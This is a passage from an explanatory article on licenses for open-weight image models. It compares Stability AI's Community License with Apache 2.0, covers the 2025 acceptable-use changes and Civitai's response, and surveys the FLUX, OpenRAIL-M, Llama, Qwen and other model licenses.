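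The OSI had little experience with AI licenses. The Open Source Initiative's *2025-12-19 Board Meeting* (2025) minutes describe ModelGo, a family of AI licenses then in its third revision, as the first "serious" open source AI license the OSI had received. ModelGo was still under review when OpenMDW arrived. The Open Source Initiative's *August 2026 Archives by thread* (2026) list 102 messages between 13 and 31 August, and it is unclear whether the OSI has reached a decision on OpenMDW since then. If the OSI demanded new wording, models already released would not be affected, because each keeps the license text it shipped with, as Dolan noted.

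## Stability AI's Community License and other restricted open-weight licenses

Stability AI revised its terms on 5 July 2024, ten days after the Open Model Initiative launched. The new Community License removed the $20 monthly fee and the 6,000-image cap, and let businesses with less than $1 million in annual revenue use SD3 Medium for free. It kept the revenue threshold, the acceptable use policy and the deletion clause, none of which would fit the initiative's idea of an open model.

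### The new terms

The Community License was an improvement for small firms. Stability AI now allowed them to run the model through a hosted service, which the free June license had barred. People who receive the model inside a finished product are exempt from the commercial terms, so a studio's customers should no longer need a license. The agreement also gives Stability AI no right to change it, whereas the company could change the Creator License every 30 days.

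Stability AI's Community License keeps the company's claim on other models trained on SD3's images, though Civitai believed Stability AI had also given that up. The license retains the old definition of derivative works and adds fine-tunes and LoRAs as examples. It does change the price, so a small business can now use such a model for free.

The license also forbids using the model or its output to "create or improve any foundational generative AI model", except Stability AI's own models and their derivatives. It does not define "foundational". According to the Q&A on Stability AI's *Select a license* page, the word means a new model architecture, and LoRAs, fine-tunes and even models retrained from scratch do not count.

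Together, the two clauses would have restricted the initiative if it had trained its base model partly on pictures generated with SD3. Comfy Org favored an improved version of SD3's architecture. If a model with that architecture counted as new, the license would have prohibited training it on those pictures. Otherwise, the model would have been a derivative work of SD3, which the initiative could not have released under MIT or Apache 2.0.

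The table sets the main terms beside those of Apache 2.0.

| | Community License | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the owner withdraw it? | The grant is "revocable", and the owner may end the agreement for any breach | The grant is "irrevocable" if the user keeps to the conditions |
| Business with over $1 million in revenue | Needs an Enterprise license | Same rights as everyone else |
| Registration | Required for commercial use | None |
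| Credit when sharing | License copy, notice, and a prominent "Powered by Stability AI" | License copy, existing notices, and a note of changed files |
| Forbidden uses | A policy that the owner can update | None |
| Training on outputs | No new foundational models; other models are derivative works | No restriction |
| User sues over infringement | All rights end | Patent license ends, and only after a patent suit |
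| When the agreement ends | User must delete the model and derivative works | No duty to delete |

The word "revocable" in Stability AI's Community License is probably less alarming than it looks, because the termination clause lets the company end the agreement only for a breach, and Stability AI explains the word the same way. A studio's lawyer would still prefer a license without the word, since Stability AI's explanation is on a web page rather than in the contract.

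### A studio that passes $1 million

Suppose a game studio earns $900,000 in a year. It registers with Stability AI, fine-tunes the model on its own characters and sells a game that uses the resulting images. It pays Stability AI nothing and owns the fine-tune. The next year it earns $1.2 million, and the increase comes entirely from an older game made without AI.

The studio's rights under the Community License end on the date its annual revenue passes $1 million, whatever the source of that revenue. It keeps the pictures it has already made, because users own their outputs, but it needs an Enterprise license to keep using the fine-tune at work. Stability AI grants those licenses "in its sole discretion" and sets the price case by case. The company has said that turning customers away would not serve its goals, so it is unlikely to refuse. The studio's main problem is having to negotiate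 after it has built its characters into the model.

It is unclear whether the studio must also delete the fine-tune. Passing the threshold ends "any licenses granted" under the agreement, but the duty to delete begins only when the agreement itself ends. On a strict reading, the studio could keep the file but not run it. If the studio kept running it without paying, Stability AI could terminate the agreement for breach and demand deletion.

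The threshold clause also ends all the licenses, including the research license, although Stability AI promises in its FAQ that research use is free at any level of revenue. The clause counts affiliates' revenue, so a studio with sales of $200,000 would lose its rights the day a large publisher bought most of its voting shares. It has no provision for a studio whose revenue falls back below $1 million.

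Under Apache 2.0, the studio would not have to do anything if its revenue grew or someone bought it. Its duties when sharing the fine-tune would stay the same.

### Who should pay for a base model

Stability AI defended the license by arguing that most people would never pay. Researchers, students, hobbyists, small businesses and volunteers who share fine-tunes could use the models for free, while Enterprise customers would fund the work. In its announcement, it also promised never to ask users to delete images or fine-tunes, "even if you never pay", provided they obeyed the law, the license and the use policy.

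That promise addresses much of what angered people about the June terms, but it covers only those to whom the free license applies, which no longer includes the studio earning $1.2 million. The license itself doesn't contain the promise and still has the deletion clause.

Civitai objected that volunteers would improve the model for free, and larger firms would then have to pay Stability AI to use the improvements. Civitai was probably one of those larger firms, so it had an interest in the matter. Volunteers would not earn anything from an Apache-licensed model either, unless they sold their fine-tunes. But no third party could charge for their work, and a volunteer could let a large studio use a LoRA for free.

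Stability AI needed a way to pay for training. Alibaba, which has released several open-weight image models, can treat them as advertising for its cloud services, but Stability AI had no comparable business to support its models. A revenue threshold was a reasonable way to charge users who could afford to pay, though it does not make the result an open model as the Open Model Initiative's founders define it.

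### The 2025 change to the use policy

Everyone who accepts the Community License must follow Stability AI's acceptable use policy, including later versions. A new version took effect on 31 July 2025. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibits non-consensual intimate images, illegal pornography, and any "content relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts, or sexual violence". The policy applies to non-commercial users and to people who run the weights on their own computers.

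Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) treated the ban on sexually explicit content as new. The site made these changes on 30 July:

- It withdrew Stability AI's "core models", including SD3 Medium and the Stable Diffusion 3.5 family, from its image generator.
- It also withdrew 563 LoRAs, merged models and other derivatives from the generator, but left them available for download.
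- It removed images rated R or higher that people had made with any of these models, fewer than 6,000 in all, and gave the uploaders seven days to save them.

The immediate damage was small because, by Civitai's account, the 563 derivatives had seen very little use. But the episode confirmed the fears that critics of the 2024 terms had about rules an owner can rewrite. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 for adult comics was allowed under the license in 2024. A year later the same work breached it, which gave Stability AI grounds to end the agreement and require deletion of the fine-tune. Users who made nothing explicit also lost access to the models in Civitai's generator.

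Two older models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, were unaffected, and Civitai continued to allow explicit images from both. This is probably because their licenses belong to the OpenRAIL family, which lists forbidden uses in the license text. Stability AI can't add to the list that users of those two models have already accepted, though it can write a longer one for its next model.

Besides restricting sexual content, the 2025 policy forbids passing off AI pictures as human-made, spreading misinformation, and creating content that discourages voting. A satirist or novelist could break some of these rules without harming anyone.

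### Use restrictions as a safeguard

The case for use-based restrictions starts with real abuse. 404 Media has repeatedly reported that people use models from Civitai to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Once a company releases a model's weights, it can't block such requests or close accounts as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. A license term may then be its only means of acting against, say, a website that sells fake nudes. Such a term can also apply in countries where the law does not yet cover this abuse.

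Use policies are also common. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that websites, social networks and public computers have long had them, although enforcement is uneven. Civitai's response in 2025 is evidence that a large platform will comply with such a policy, even one it dislikes.

The reply is that the worst users are the least likely to comply. Someone who makes abusive images at home has already decided to ignore the law or other people's rights, and the model's owner will probably never find out. The restrictions burden lawful users more, because they have to work out what vague terms mean. Fontana, the Red Hat lawyer, said in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that the restrictions in such licenses "may be well intended in some cases but are difficult to interpret".

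Pressures other than licensing have also changed platforms' behavior. In May 2025, Civitai banned models designed to produce the likeness of real people, citing payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The ban applied regardless of the base model's license. Civitai and Invoke had also committed to a set of child-safety principles and agreed to publish regular progress reports (Portnoff, 2025, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*).

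Developers can also build safeguards into a model, as the initiative's founders proposed. Black Forest Labs, a German company founded by former Stability AI researchers, did this with its small image model FLUX.2 [klein] 4B. It filtered sexual images and known child abuse material out of the training data, then trained the model further to suppress what remained. Outside testers tried to make it produce abusive images from prompts and from uploaded photographs. The company then released the weights under Apache 2.0. The model card, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, lists prohibited uses but states that nothing in the card restricts the license.

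Training protects against casual misuse by everyone who runs the released model, but a determined person can undo it with a fine-tune. License terms add some protection, mainly by deterring businesses and platforms that have something to lose. That protection does not require a policy the owner can change at will. A fixed list of serious abuses would give the owner much the same grounds for action and spare lawful users an unexpected new ban, though the OSI would reject even that list.

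### OpenRAIL-M, FLUX and Llama

CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the license of the early Stable Diffusion models, comes closest to this compromise. It grants a perpetual and irrevocable copyright license and allows commercial use at any level of revenue, and the licensor claims no rights in the generated pictures. An attachment lists forbidden uses, such as harming minors and spreading false information to hurt people. Anyone who shares the model or a fine-tune must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The studio in the example could keep using an OpenRAIL-M model after passing $1 million in revenue, as long as it avoided the listed uses.

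Black Forest Labs allows much less with its larger models. Its *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* lets businesses test a model but not use it in production, so the studio would have needed a paid license even at $900,000. The license bans military, surveillance and biometric uses, and requires users either to run content filters or to review the pictures before passing them on. It is also less secure than Stability AI's license because the company can end it at any time by giving notice, even if the user has done nothing wrong.

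The license is unclear about whether users may sell the pictures they generate. It lets people use outputs for any purpose, including commercial ones, "except as expressly prohibited herein", but a later clause prohibits commercial use of "any data produced by the FLUX Model", which on its face includes the pictures. The older Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* contained a further contradiction because it defined non-commercial use as use that brought in no payment from the model "or its output". Version 2.1 dropped those three words but kept the clause about data. The company presumably means to let people sell their pictures, but a cautious business would want written confirmation.

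Both versions forbid training a competing model on the outputs. When the license ends, users must stop using and sharing the weights, but they don't have to delete them. Black Forest Labs' paid license, the *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, requires customers to delete the models and all derivatives when their license expires. It also requires them to report data such as how many images they generate.

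Ten months after the launch, Invoke, one of the initiative's founders, was nevertheless offering its paying customers a leading model under license from another firm, FLUX [dev]. Invoke's *Flux [dev] Model Commercial Use Terms* (2025) state that Black Forest Labs licensed the model to Invoke and that customers could use it commercially only through Invoke's hosted service.

The license for Meta's Llama text models is the best-known example of a restricted license that the public often takes for open source. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission, a requirement that affects only the largest technology firms. TechTarget also lists geographic limits, use restrictions and a ban on training competing models. Since Llama 3.1, however, Meta has allowed such training if the new model's name begins with "Llama".

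Restricted licenses remain common. TechTarget cites a May 2026 survey by Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk, who looked at 40 models that were not fully closed. Half qualified as "open weights" under a classification the G7 countries published soon afterwards, and the other half only as "weights available", a category for models whose terms may restrict use.

### Image models under Apache 2.0

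In June 2024 the founders saw no prospect of a good base model under a license they could accept. Since then, several companies have released one. For example, Alibaba released its first Qwen image model on 4 August 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Qwen-Image*). It has 20 billion parameters, about ten times as many as SD3 Medium, and is licensed under Apache 2.0, according to its model card.

Another Alibaba team, Tongyi-MAI, made Z-Image, which has 6 billion parameters and is also licensed under Apache 2.0. The *Z-Image* model card recommends it as a base for LoRAs because it is not distilled. Distillation makes a model faster by training it to produce a picture in fewer steps, but it tends to make the pictures less varied and the model harder to fine-tune. Z-Image is therefore close to what the founders wanted, a general model for others to build on.

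FLUX.2 [klein] 4B followed on 15 January 2026, according to Vercel's *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B* page. It also comes in an undistilled version for fine-tuning, and runs on a good home graphics card. Users cannot tell from the name "klein" alone which license applies. The 4-billion-parameter versions are under Apache 2.0 and the 9-billion-parameter versions are under the non-commercial license, according to the announcement, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]*. A studio that fine-tunes the larger model by mistake has no right to use the result in its work.

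A permissive license on one model also doesn't guarantee that the next will have one. When Alibaba launched Qwen-Image-2.0 in February 2026 without releasing the weights, most users expected it to release them later under Apache 2.0, as it had before, according to The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy and PowerPoint slides with near-perfect text accuracy*. That September, the company released the weights of Qwen-Image-2.1 under a research license. Businesses need a separate license, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1* (2026). TechNode still described the release as open source in the headline of *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026), much as The Decoder had done with SD3 Medium.

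Black Forest Labs changed its terms too. In *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the company announced a 5.6-billion-parameter model under its own "FLUX Kommunity License". By the company's own tests, the new model makes better pictures than the 9-billion-parameter klein. People who built on the older Apache-licensed models keep their rights to those models, because the grant is irrevocable, but they cannot assume they may use the newer ones in their business.

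Some top image models still have permissive licenses. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, published the weights of Ming-Image-0.2-Design under the MIT License on 25 November 2026. *Ant Group Open-Sources Ming-Image-0.2-Design* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the model led all open-weight models on the text-to-image leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a testing firm. Nvidia released its first image generator the same day. Anyone can download its weights, but *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reported that they may be used only for non-commercial research and evaluation.
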